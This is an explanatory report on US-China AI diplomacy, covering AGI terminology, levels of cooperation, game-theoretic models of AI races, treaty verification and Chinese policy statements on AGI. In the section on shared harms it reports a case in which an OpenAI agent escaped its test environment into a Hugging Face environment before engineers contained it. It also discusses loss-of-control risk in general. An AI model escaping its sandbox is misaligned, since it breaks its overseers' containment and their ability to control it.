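# Prospects for International Cooperation on Advanced AI: Chinese Attitudes toward AGI, US-China Talks and the Means of Verifying a Treaty

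## What would be negotiated, and who decides

International cooperation on advanced AI covers any agreement between governments about how companies, laboratories and armed forces build, test and use the most capable AI systems. Most proposals focus on the United States and China, because nearly all leading developers work in one of the two. By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to create a direct line for warnings about serious incidents. No treaty between them limits what either may build. A stronger agreement would have to define what it restricts, but several basic terms have more than one meaning.

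### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A rule about frontier models therefore needs a threshold that someone updates as models improve. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports that in the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber-defence agency CISA and the Treasury are to develop a secret benchmark, which the NSA will use to classify new models. Secrecy may suit a domestic programme, but a treaty with China could hardly use the same benchmark, since Chinese developers would not know when they had crossed the threshold.

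Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Neither has an agreed test, and many proposals therefore rely on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which can be measured in operations (FLOP). Large amounts of compute require chips, buildings and electricity, which outsiders have some chance of detecting.

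Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has published its parameters, the numbers set during training. No government can recall the parameters once they are published, so any rule about such models has to take effect before release.

The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, which handles many tasks instead of one. A footnote to GovAI's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* gives three English translations, depending on context. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "general purpose AI" for a Chinese essay on the contest over AI narratives. Official usage partly supports that choice. According to an article archived at Personal Learnings, the term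 appeared in the readout of a 2023 meeting of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, and the Party newspaper People's Daily later explained it as "general" in contrast to "specialised" AI.

Other analysts at the same Georgetown centre disagree. CSET's *Chinese artificial general intelligence myths and misinformation* traces the Chinese term to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised in English as AGI. Both accounts can be true, since the origin of a term does not determine what an official means by it years later. China's new five-year plan, published in March 2026, includes a short phrase about exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. A post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, read this as a commitment to AGI, but a commenter replied that "general-purpose"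 was the better translation. A treaty in two languages would have to define the capability it covers rather than rely on the name.

English usage also became unstable in September 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump had argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The legal definition stayed the same. It covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, according to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), so it includes spam filters. But "super intelligence" already described hypothetical machines that exceed human capabilities across broad tasks, as Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence'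 Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) pointed out.

Both senses appeared in the news within days of each other. On 23 September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covered a plan by two progressive members of Congress to ban superintelligence in the older sense. Two days later, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which is about AI in general. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, both countries had agreed to use the new term. China's foreign ministry was cooler, saying it "respects" the American choice, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The meaning may shift again. The order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new legal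 definition, and in October Trump said the White House was considering how to tell the two terms apart, according to The News International's *Trump draws a crucial line between ‘artificial intelligence’ and ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

### Five levels of cooperation

Agreements on AI range from very light commitments to very heavy ones. Five levels cover most of what governments and researchers have proposed.

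The lightest option is exchanging information. In November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two countries expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Each government chooses what to hand over, so there is nothing to inspect. Some trust is still necessary, because a government that shares a good method for testing whether a model can help build a weapon also shows the other side how to draw that ability out.

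The next subject is warning of incidents, as with the direct line, or incident channel, that the two governments agreed to create in September 2026. The receiver has to believe the warning, and the sender has to trust that admitting a failure will not invite punishment or attack. This requires no inspectors, but the parties need a shared idea of what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted that this definition was unclear when the White House announced the channel. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, proposes a smaller start. The relevant agencies would first name emergency contact points and build a fuller crisis mechanism later.

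Common testing standards require more. Xiao, for example, proposes a joint technical working group that would meet regularly and work toward shared evaluation methods, pre-release tests and incident reporting. If each country tests its own models and reports the results, the other has to trust the tester and trust that the released model is the one that was tested. Checking either point requires access to the model or a third party that both sides accept, but companies guard their models closely.

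Limits on particular uses or capabilities form the fourth level. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, a statement that Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes as the first of its kind between the two leaders. Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. To check a limit on military use, inspectors would have to look inside command systems, which no military will readily allow, while checking a limit on a capability would mean testing models for the forbidden skill. The 2024 statement came with no inspection, which is probably a large part of why two rivals could make it.

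The most demanding commitments, such as an international version of the superintelligence ban proposed in Congress, would limit development itself. Each side would have to be confident that the other was not secretly training a forbidden system, and a mistake might be impossible to repair. Much depends on breakout time, which is how long a party would need to gain a decisive result once it started cheating. If that time is short, inspectors would have to find violations quickly, so they would need to know at all times where the large stocks of chips are and how they are being used. It is a separate technical question whether anyone can gather this information without exposing military and commercial secrets.

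What Washington and Beijing have actually agreed since May 2026 sits at the two lightest levels.

### Shared harms and opposed ones

Which of these commitments a government will accept depends partly on the harm it wants to prevent. The easiest to agree on is misuse by third parties, such as criminals or terrorists who might use AI to attack power grids or develop biological weapons. Neither government gains from such misuse, and each is safer if the other also guards its models, since a group shut out of American systems could turn to Chinese ones. In a May 2026 CNBC interview that Geopolitechs reproduced, Bessent said the purpose of the talks was to make sure "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Xiao also sees preventing such misuse as the clearest opportunity for early cooperation.

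A measure that serves a common interest can still burden one side more than the other. The surest way to keep a powerful model away from strangers is to keep its weights private. But China's government has encouraged an open-source AI ecosystem through the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. A rule against open release would therefore burden Chinese developers more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which keep their best models closed.

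Accidents and loss of control are mostly a shared danger too. Xiao cites a case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and engineers contained it with help from an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A worse failure could cross borders just as easily. But precautions take time, and a government that sees its rival close behind will want the rival to slow down first.

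The two governments' interests are more divided on military escalation, because both want to avoid an unintended war but neither wants to give up military AI. Xiao describes how an erroneous warning or an unintended AI-enabled cyber action could look like a deliberate attack, with little time for the other side to learn that it wasn't. That risk gives both governments a reason to communicate and to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions, but much less reason to restrict the weapons themselves.

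The United States and China directly oppose each other on whether one state should dominate AI. A 2025 executive order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025), and an order of June 2026 again names "our global AI dominance" as a goal (Federal Register, 2026). Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI, according to a June report by Seth (2026), *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*. In September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the race, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*. Beijing sees American dominance as the harm to prevent. After Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies, China's commerce ministry complained of "AI hegemonism", according to Xiao.

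No agreement can protect each country from the other's lead, because any step that narrows the lead helps one side at the other's expense. The exception would be if both governments feared losing the race more than they hoped to win it. They might then both prefer a mutual limit, depending on what they expect AGI to be.

Bargaining over any one of these harms is awkward because they all arise from the same models and chips. A halt meant to prevent loss of control would also preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began. Trump described the problem to Fox News in May 2026, in remarks transcribed by Geopolitechs. He said it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", but added that "we want to have some guardrails".

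### Who decides

In China, the Party, headed by Xi Jinping, decides major questions through its Politburo and the smaller Politburo Standing Committee. The State Council, the executive branch of the government, turns those decisions into policy. Below it, several bodies share responsibility for AI. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research policy, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry. The National Development and Reform Commission handles economic planning, while the Cyberspace Administration regulates online services, including public chatbots. The foreign ministry handles negotiations with other governments.

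At the first official US-China talks on AI, in May 2024, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and the four more technical bodies attended in support, according to Geopolitechs. The State Department and the National Security Council, which is the president's security staff, led the American side, with officials who specialised in AI safety and critical technologies. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington treated them as a channel for managing AI risk. To go beyond an exchange of views and commit to a testing standard, for example, a Chinese diplomat would have needed the agreement of agencies that attended in support.

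The Treasury has since taken the lead on the American side. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented the proposal to Chinese officials in September 2026 and kept export controls on chips out of the discussion. The Commerce Department administers those controls, which China strongly objected to in the 2024 talks. Bessent therefore does not run the policy that Beijing most wants to change, and only the president can trade concessions on export controls for concessions in the talks.

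Authority within the White House is spreading to more people. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with Bessent and Vice President JD Vance as members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). According to Wiley's summary of a September speech at the UN Security Council, Kratsios, the science adviser, argued that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. The administration is therefore holding talks with China while opposing the kind of institution a strong treaty would probably need.

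In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must consent to a formal treaty before the president can ratify it. A president can make lesser agreements alone, but a successor can drop them just as easily. Chinese negotiators therefore have some reason to ask whether an American promise would outlast the president who made it. Congress also writes the laws that would bind American companies to a treaty's terms. By September 2026 members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). In China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies treaties, but the Party leadership will have made the real decision earlier.

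In both countries, much of the knowledge that an agreement would need lies outside government. Companies, universities and specialist groups understand the risks of frontier models best, while governments have the power to make policy and manage crises, which Xiao calls an "expertise-authority gap". The Trump administration has mostly relied on persuasion to bridge it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised working with AI companies over regulating them. Bessent said in May that everything the leading companies had done with the government was voluntary. Voluntary cooperation is enough for exchanging test methods. But if Washington promised Beijing that every American frontier model would pass a common test before release, companies could later withdraw unless Congress had first given the government the power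 to hold them to the promise.

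## How beliefs about AGI change the case for an agreement

Whether a government would accept binding limits on AI, and the inspections that go with them, depends on what it expects AI to become. Four beliefs matter most: whether AGI is near, whether the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance, how likely a race is to end in catastrophe, and what the rival believes about all three. Two governments that differ on one of these can reach opposite conclusions about the same draft treaty.

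In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) find that the usual argument for racing to build AGI needs all four of these assumptions: someone can build AGI soon; whoever controls it gets a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to take control over everyone else; a country's security depends on who gets that advantage; and some other country is racing or soon will be. The risk of catastrophe is not among the four. Many advocates of racing accept that AGI could escape human control, but some reply that safety researchers need the more capable models a race would produce.

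### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose whether to race for AGI or hold back. Mutual restraint is worth 3 points to each, winning is worth 10, losing is worth −10, and a catastrophe that ruins both is worth −100. These figures are illustrative, chosen to show how the case for racing or holding back changes when one of them changes.

A state that races alone wins unless its own project ends in catastrophe. If it puts the probability of catastrophe at q, its expected payoff is 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q. If it held back too, its payoff would be 3. Racing alone therefore has the higher expected payoff when q is below 7/110, or about 6.4%. Above that level, a government that trusts its rival to hold back will also hold back, even without inspectors.

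Suppose that if both states race, each has an even chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is still q. The possible win and the possible loss cancel out, so each state expects −100q. A state that holds back while its rival races either loses or shares in the rival's catastrophe, so it expects −10 − 90q.

| What happens | Payoff to a state if q = 2% | Payoff to a state if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
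| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 7.8 | −1 |
| Both race | −2 | −10 |
| It holds back alone | −11.8 | −19 |

At 2% this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race and each ends up with −2 when it could have had 3. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces this thought experiment to RAND's own work in the 1950s.

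At 10%, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, though any one of them can run off after a rabbit. Every hunter prefers the stag. Similarly, both states now prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but each would still rather race than be the only one to hold back.

Much of the dispute over the "AI race" is about which of these games it is, and the answers differ mostly because they start from different assumptions. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call superintelligence a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. They argue that the assumptions that make the prize look worth racing for also make the race extremely dangerous. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) instead treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma in which safety falls to the lowest viable level. But its model defines a state's security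 as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. This formula leaves out catastrophe, so no level of danger could give a state in the model a reason to stop.

Inspection can still make restraint the better choice when q is only 2%. Suppose a state caught cheating gets 0. If inspectors catch cheating with probability d, cheating is worth 7.8(1 − d), which drops to 3 when d reaches about 62%. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, solves a similar game in which a detection rate of only 32% is enough, mainly because the temptation is much smaller, with successful cheating worth 3.2 against 2.5 for complying. Gan also points out that at this threshold an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68% of the time. A 32% chance of being caught may deter a calculating government, but it gives the other side little protection if that government miscalculates. Neither threshold is an estimate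 of how often real inspectors would catch cheating.

A smaller prize for winning can make inspection unnecessary. If winning is worth 4 instead of 10, a government that races alone at q = 2% expects about 1.9, less than the 3 it would get from restraint. A government that came to believe an AGI lead would be brief could therefore keep a promise it would otherwise break.

A lead might be brief, or at least hard to use. Gan simulates a three-year pause in which the weaker country cheats from the first day and the leader never responds. The weaker country overtakes the leader's frozen capability. But once the leader restarts, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because the weaker country had relied heavily on the leader's ideas and its own research is much slower. In this case, cheating wins only if a temporary lead is enough to do something irreversible.

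A more elaborate model gives similar results. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) sets the risk of catastrophe from racing to superintelligence at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers, and examines how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little doubt that superintelligence is possible, its formulas give two thresholds. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival once the harm from a catastrophe reaches about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. It will pause against a racing rival only when the harm reaches nearly nine times that value. Between these thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt, where each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If the winner's advantage falls by 30%, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8.

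In the paper's equations, however, a state that "pauses" can still reach superintelligence first, and does so with complete safety. This is closer to careful development than to a ban, and states would presumably find it easier to accept.

### What each kind of government would sign

A government that doubts AGI is coming might see a 1% chance of it within the life of a treaty. With q at 2%, a cheating rival would take it from 3 points to −11.8 if AGI arrived, a loss of 14.8. At a 1% chance of AGI, the expected loss is only about 0.15. The government gives up little by promising not to build AGI, since it does not expect anyone to build it. But inspectors in its data centres would threaten its secrets immediately, while protecting it from something it considers remote. In Gan's model, no state accepts a monitoring burden greater than its expected gain from the agreement.

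A state that signs a treaty while doubting AGI may not stay committed to it. It may change its mind after a breakthrough, and it will then be in a treaty with no means of checking whether the other party is complying.

A government that believes AGI is powerful but not dangerous sets q at zero. Racing alone is then worth 10 to it, and it will race unless the chance of detection is at least 70%. If it also puts its own chance of winning above 65%, it prefers an open race even to a perfectly enforced agreement. According to an essay in Lawfare, participants in the race believe the winner will "rule the world". That belief leaves little to negotiate unless each side also fears losing.

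For a government that believes in both the power and the danger of AGI, racing at q = 10% is worth −1 even if it is certain to win, so it has reason to bargain from any position. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding existential and systemic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. The danger could also be something short of extinction. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Yuan, 2026), which introduces a RAND report to Chinese readers, highlights the report's argument that both countries share an interest in not losing their capacity for self-determination.

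Fear does not always lead to restraint, however. Suppose a lone race carries a 5% risk, but two hurried races at once carry 20%. Racing alone is worth 4.5, more than mutual restraint. A mutual race is worth −20, worse than the −14.5 from sitting out while the other side races. This is the game of Chicken, in which each side wants to race if it can get the other to back down. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), a classic article on how states that want only safety come to threaten each other, describes the tactics that follow, such as making commitments and appearing irrational. If a government openly dreads a race, its rival may threaten one to extract concessions.

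The two governments may also belong to different types. If one puts q at 10% and the other at 2%, the first would keep an uninspected agreement and the second would break it. How much inspection the agreement needs therefore depends on the less worried government. Each side has reason to convince the other that the danger is real, but a rival that is behind may suspect that the warnings are a trick to slow it down.

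### How a mistaken belief can start a race

Suppose both governments put q at 10%, so that both prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. Each still has to guess what the other will do. With the payoffs in the table, a state should hold back only if it is at least 69% sure that its rival will. At even odds, holding back is worth −8 and racing is worth −5.5, so it races. The rival reasons the same way, so both end up with −10 instead of 3, and each can point to the other's programme as proof that its suspicion was right.

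Jervis explains why such suspicions are hard to dispel. Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less safe. Its leaders know they mean no harm and assume the rival knows it too, so when the rival objects or arms itself, they take this as a sign of aggression. Jervis also cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum covered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one, and if both did. It left out the possibility that neither would, which made building look like the obvious choice.

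The best-known American call for an AGI race similarly does not mention mutual restraint. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, put AGI first among its main recommendations. USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with long-term contracts for companies and a special priority rating for AI supplies. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. One of them, Jacob Helberg, warned that China's rapid progress could shift global power, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

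The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence behind the commission's recommendation "threadbare". Writing in The Wire China in 2025, the researchers Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued that China did not appear to be racing to AGI and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. They saw a race between American companies, which cited the Chinese threat when they lobbied against regulation. Chinese leaders' beliefs are harder to determine than either side of this argument suggests. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke were right, the commission was proposing to race a country that was not racing, and its recommendation would have given Chinese officials who read it more reason to start.

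One company's plans can also be mistaken for a national strategy. Roussel and colleagues describe how the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued against a moratorium by citing Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, who had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Wu's plan is evidence that a major Chinese company is interested in superintelligence, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would refuse a mutual limit.

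Governments can't solve the problem just by trusting each other more. Jervis gives equal weight to the danger of trusting too much. He points to British leaders in the 1930s, who treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances and whose policy helped to destroy Europe. In the example above, a state that holds back in the mistaken belief that its rival will too gets −19, the worst result in the table. Inspection helps because it lets a willing state check on its rival before committing itself. Jervis also suggests dividing a large bargain into a series of small ones, so that one betrayal does little damage and each completed step gives some evidence about the next.

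Information about a rival can still do harm, depending on what it reveals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The fastest team wins, and its AI is more likely to cause a disaster the more safety the team gave up. The model also includes a level of "enmity" between teams. At the maximum level, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

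In a model with two teams at maximum enmity, where skill varies over the same range as safety, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows how capable anyone is. If both know both teams' capabilities, it rises to about 67%, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and about 42%. With five teams at maximum enmity, none of which knows the others' abilities, the chance of disaster is 80%.

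The teams in the model cannot make an agreement, so its results are not an argument against verifying one. The results do suggest that inspectors should confirm that neither side is racing, but should not reveal exactly how close the two sides are.

### Agreeing on the terms

The example gives both states 3 points for restraint, as though there were only one possible treaty. In practice they would have to choose among many and would disagree about which is best. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that almost every attempt at international cooperation starts with this bargaining problem, and that the prisoner's dilemma describes only the later problem of getting each party to comply.

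An uneven bargain also needs more inspection. Suppose a treaty freezes development while the United States is ahead, so that restraint is worth 5 to Washington and 1 to Beijing. At q = 2%, a detection rate of 36% would deter Washington from cheating, but deterring Beijing would require 87%. Better terms for China could therefore reduce the amount of inspection needed, but American negotiators would have to give up part of their lead to offer them.

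Political scientists had long argued that rivals cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for many years, since each can punish cheating later. Fearon agrees that a long future makes a deal easier to enforce, but argues that it also makes the parties bargain harder, because they will live with the terms for longer, and they may delay in the hope of something better. States would therefore have reason to bargain hard over a permanent cap on AI.

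The prospect of later punishment helps enforce agreements, but AGI may remove it. A state that thinks the winner of a race to AGI will dominate forever does not expect anyone to be able to punish it later for cheating.

### Limits of the model

The payoffs are guesses, and the value assigned to a catastrophe matters far more than the rest. If it is −1,000 instead of −100, the risk needed to sustain restraint without inspections falls from 6.4% to about 0.7%. An official who counts only present citizens and one who counts all future generations could therefore agree on every technical fact and still disagree about the treaty. Fearon similarly complains that theory offers no guidance on which preferences to assign in two-by-two games, so most of the argument ends up being about that choice. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* goes further and argues that the prisoner's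 dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states.

A state's choices also depend on its domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out the "nested games" within each country, such as the American four-year presidential cycle, which rewards short-term decisions. A president might value a visible lead before an election more than a lower risk ten years later, and a company might press its government to race to increase its own profits. Since a new government can drop its predecessor's promises, a rival has to estimate what the next government will believe as well as what the present one believes.

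Leaders may also sign for reasons that have nothing to do with AGI, such as prestige or better trade terms. These rewards discourage cheating only if the state would lose them when caught. If a side deal on trade adds 2 points that the state receives on signing and keeps whatever happens, its reason to cheat is unchanged and detection still has to reach 62%. If the benefit instead ends when inspectors catch the state cheating, the necessary rate falls to about 49%. Trade can therefore help to sustain an AI agreement, but it also makes the signature poor evidence of what a government believes about AGI.

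## What the Chinese leadership says about AGI

Outsiders have to infer how soon Chinese leaders expect AGI, and what risk of catastrophe they would accept, mostly from what the Party and the government publish. Experienced readers have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from the same texts. Some believe that Beijing has made AGI a central goal of the state without announcing it. Others believe that Chinese leaders mainly want useful AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and have no special interest in building AGI first. If the first group is right, a limit on AGI would take away something Beijing badly wants. If the second is right, Beijing could easily give up AGI, but would see little reason to let inspectors into its data centres.

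### How to read a Party text

Analysts first consider the rank of a statement's source. Xi's own words and the official summaries of Politburo meetings carry the most weight. State Council documents and the five-year plans, which ministries and provinces have to carry out, come next. *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal, and *People's Daily* rank lower because they print scholars and commentators as well as leaders, though their editors are unlikely to print anything the leadership would strongly object to. An article in the printed *Qiushi* outranks one that appears only on its website. When *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal, ran essays on AI by three experts in June 2026, the editors offered them only "for readers' reference".

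Wording is another clue. Officials repeat approved phrases almost word for word, so a new phrase can signal a change in the official line. But a single use proves little, so analysts watch whether higher-ranking officials, or many of the same rank, start using the phrase too.

Translation can make a Chinese text seem to refer to AGI when it doesn't, or hide a reference that is there. The Party press uses 通用人工智能 in both senses, so readers have to work out the meaning sentence by sentence. In January 2026, People's Daily published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence"), a conversation between one of its commentators, Peng Fei, and the scientist Zeng Yi (彭飞, 曾毅, 2026). Peng opened by remarking on people's enthusiasm for 通用人工智能 before turning to superintelligence. He evidently meant AGI, and the English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development*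 (2026), uses "artificial general intelligence" in its introduction.

Because statements are easy to make, analysts also look for signs of a central AGI project, such as a budget, a body in charge, or a concentration of scarce chips and researchers. The absence of these signs is evidence against such a project but does not rule one out, since a secret programme might leave no public trace.

### The record from 2017 to the new five-year plan

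The State Council's *New Generation AI Development Plan* of July 2017 set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its research topics included "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, makes the best-developed argument that AGI is a state goal. It starts from this phrase, which it takes as evidence that general intelligence was a core target from the beginning. But it later states that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence"), although the phrase it quotes contains that term. The phrase shows that the drafters had some kind of general AI in mind, but it names a topic for theoretical research and does not commit China to building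 such a system.

In October 2018 Xi chaired a Politburo study session on AI, where he called the technology a "key strategic lever" in global competition and urged scientists to explore its uncharted areas. Jamestown acknowledges that he did not mention AGI but argues that his programme presupposed it. This argument is weak, because if speeches show an AGI goal whether or not they mention AGI, no speech could count as evidence against that goal.

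At the next study session on AI, in April 2025, Xi told the Politburo to get in early and win the advantage. He wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, and hardware and software that China controls itself. He also wanted companies to lead a system that joins research to industry and helps to modernise traditional sectors. Jamestown reads the session, which came a few months after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, as a "tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon". Xi's phrases could fit that reading, but they could equally describe policy for other industries, such as electric cars. Jamestown's chronology also omits the Politburo's 2023 readout, which did use the ambiguous term 通用人工智能.

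The inference is weakest for the summer of 2025. In June the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told its units to coordinate "general large models and industry-specific large models", two kinds of product that already existed. A general large model, such as ChatGPT, answers questions on any subject, while an industry-specific one might inspect steel or read X-rays. Jamestown, which reported the instruction, concluded that AGI was now part of the "operating system" of industrial strategy, but the ministry's units could follow the instruction without considering AGI.

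Two months later the State Council issued its opinions on the "AI+" initiative, which set milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. They call for scientific foundation models, AI agents and companies that organise their work around AI. Jamestown concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". None of the passages it quotes names AGI. They do show that the Chinese leadership expects very capable AI to change the whole economy, a weaker claim that is still important for anyone negotiating with Beijing.

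The 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) supports the AGI reading better than any of these, because it mentions exploring development paths for 通用人工智能. Beijing's city government had used nearly the same words in a set of measures in May 2023, which included "exploring new paths toward AGI" through brain-inspired systems and embodied AI (AI that acts in the physical world, usually through robots). General-purpose chatbots already existed by then, so the city probably meant something beyond them. If the national planners borrowed the phrase, they probably meant AGI too, and the wording had moved from a city policy to the country's highest-ranking economic plan in three years.

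The word "exploring" still doesn't commit anyone to a result. The plan's broader passage on AI describes China's plentiful data, complete industrial base and many places to apply AI, and calls for an expanded "AI+" programme and a "revolutionary leap" in productivity. Yang Jianlei (杨建磊, 2026) quotes the passage in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), one of the three essays in *Hongqi Wengao*.

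### The case that AGI is a state goal

Jamestown bases its argument on policy as well as vocabulary. In what officials call the "new national system", the state builds computing centres, funds research programmes and sets standards for evaluating models, while it looks to companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to put breakthroughs to use at scale. On this view, spreading AI through the economy brings growth and political support, and frontier research frees China from foreign technology. A government that thinks this way has no need to choose between useful AI and AGI, so its enthusiasm for AI in steelworks is not evidence that it doesn't care about AGI.

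Writers close to the state have used competitive language in 2026 that fits this account. *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* ("Accurately grasping the AI frontier and the competitive landscape"), a *Qiushi* article by Yu Xiaohui (2026), described faster AI development as a strategic question for China. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute. *Seizing the Commanding Heights of the Intelligent Era* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a survey by *Qiushi*'s economics editors and another research institute, placed China in the first tier of AI powers and at a "critical window". Chinese leaders who hear this from their own advisers may be reluctant to accept a treaty that freezes the current order.

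China also has state-backed institutes whose declared purpose is AGI. The best known is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), which the city set up in 2020 with support from the science and education ministries. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, is a computer vision expert who returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. According to Jamestown, BIGAI's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of a human being. In 2024 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Software opened a centre for AGI software. In April 2025 Shanghai followed with a programme that divided AGI into five fields, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. CSET has documented how Wuhan is introducing embodied AI into industry, commerce and public administration, partly to pursue AGI through real-world data.

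These institutes strongly suggest that the Chinese state has some interest in AGI, but they are not much like a Manhattan Project. Some of them are looking for alternatives to the enormous language models on which American companies have staked most of their money, and BIGAI's programme was a long-term research bet made before ChatGPT existed. The funding Jamestown describes is also scattered. For example, Anhui province offered subsidies to the winners of an AGI application competition, and Inner Mongolia held its own competition with more than 120 companies. Jamestown cites no central budget for AGI and no single body with the power to direct the leading laboratories.

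*How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) quotes Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge gradually, through contact with the physical world. Americans more often imagine a sudden leap in which software improves itself. Qian suggests that each view reflects the country's strengths, since China is short of advanced chips but strong in robotics, while the United States has the chips but is weaker in robotics. These expectations matter for a treaty because an agreement that monitored only huge training runs would be designed around the American view. A government that expects AGI to arrive slowly also has less reason to think the first country to reach it will dominate forever.

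### The case that Beijing puts use first

Analysts who have followed Chinese AI policy for years, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, hold the opposing view. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no Chinese race to AGI in 2025, and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Thompson something similar. Sheehan said that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, which is why his government's largest AI policy is about AI plus manufacturing or AI plus scientific research. He also called AI "far and away the technology they care the most about", referring to Chinese leaders. In his account, Americans fit each safety incident and each solved mathematics problem into a story about how close AGI is, while China's leaders look at the same events without having decided in advance where they lead.

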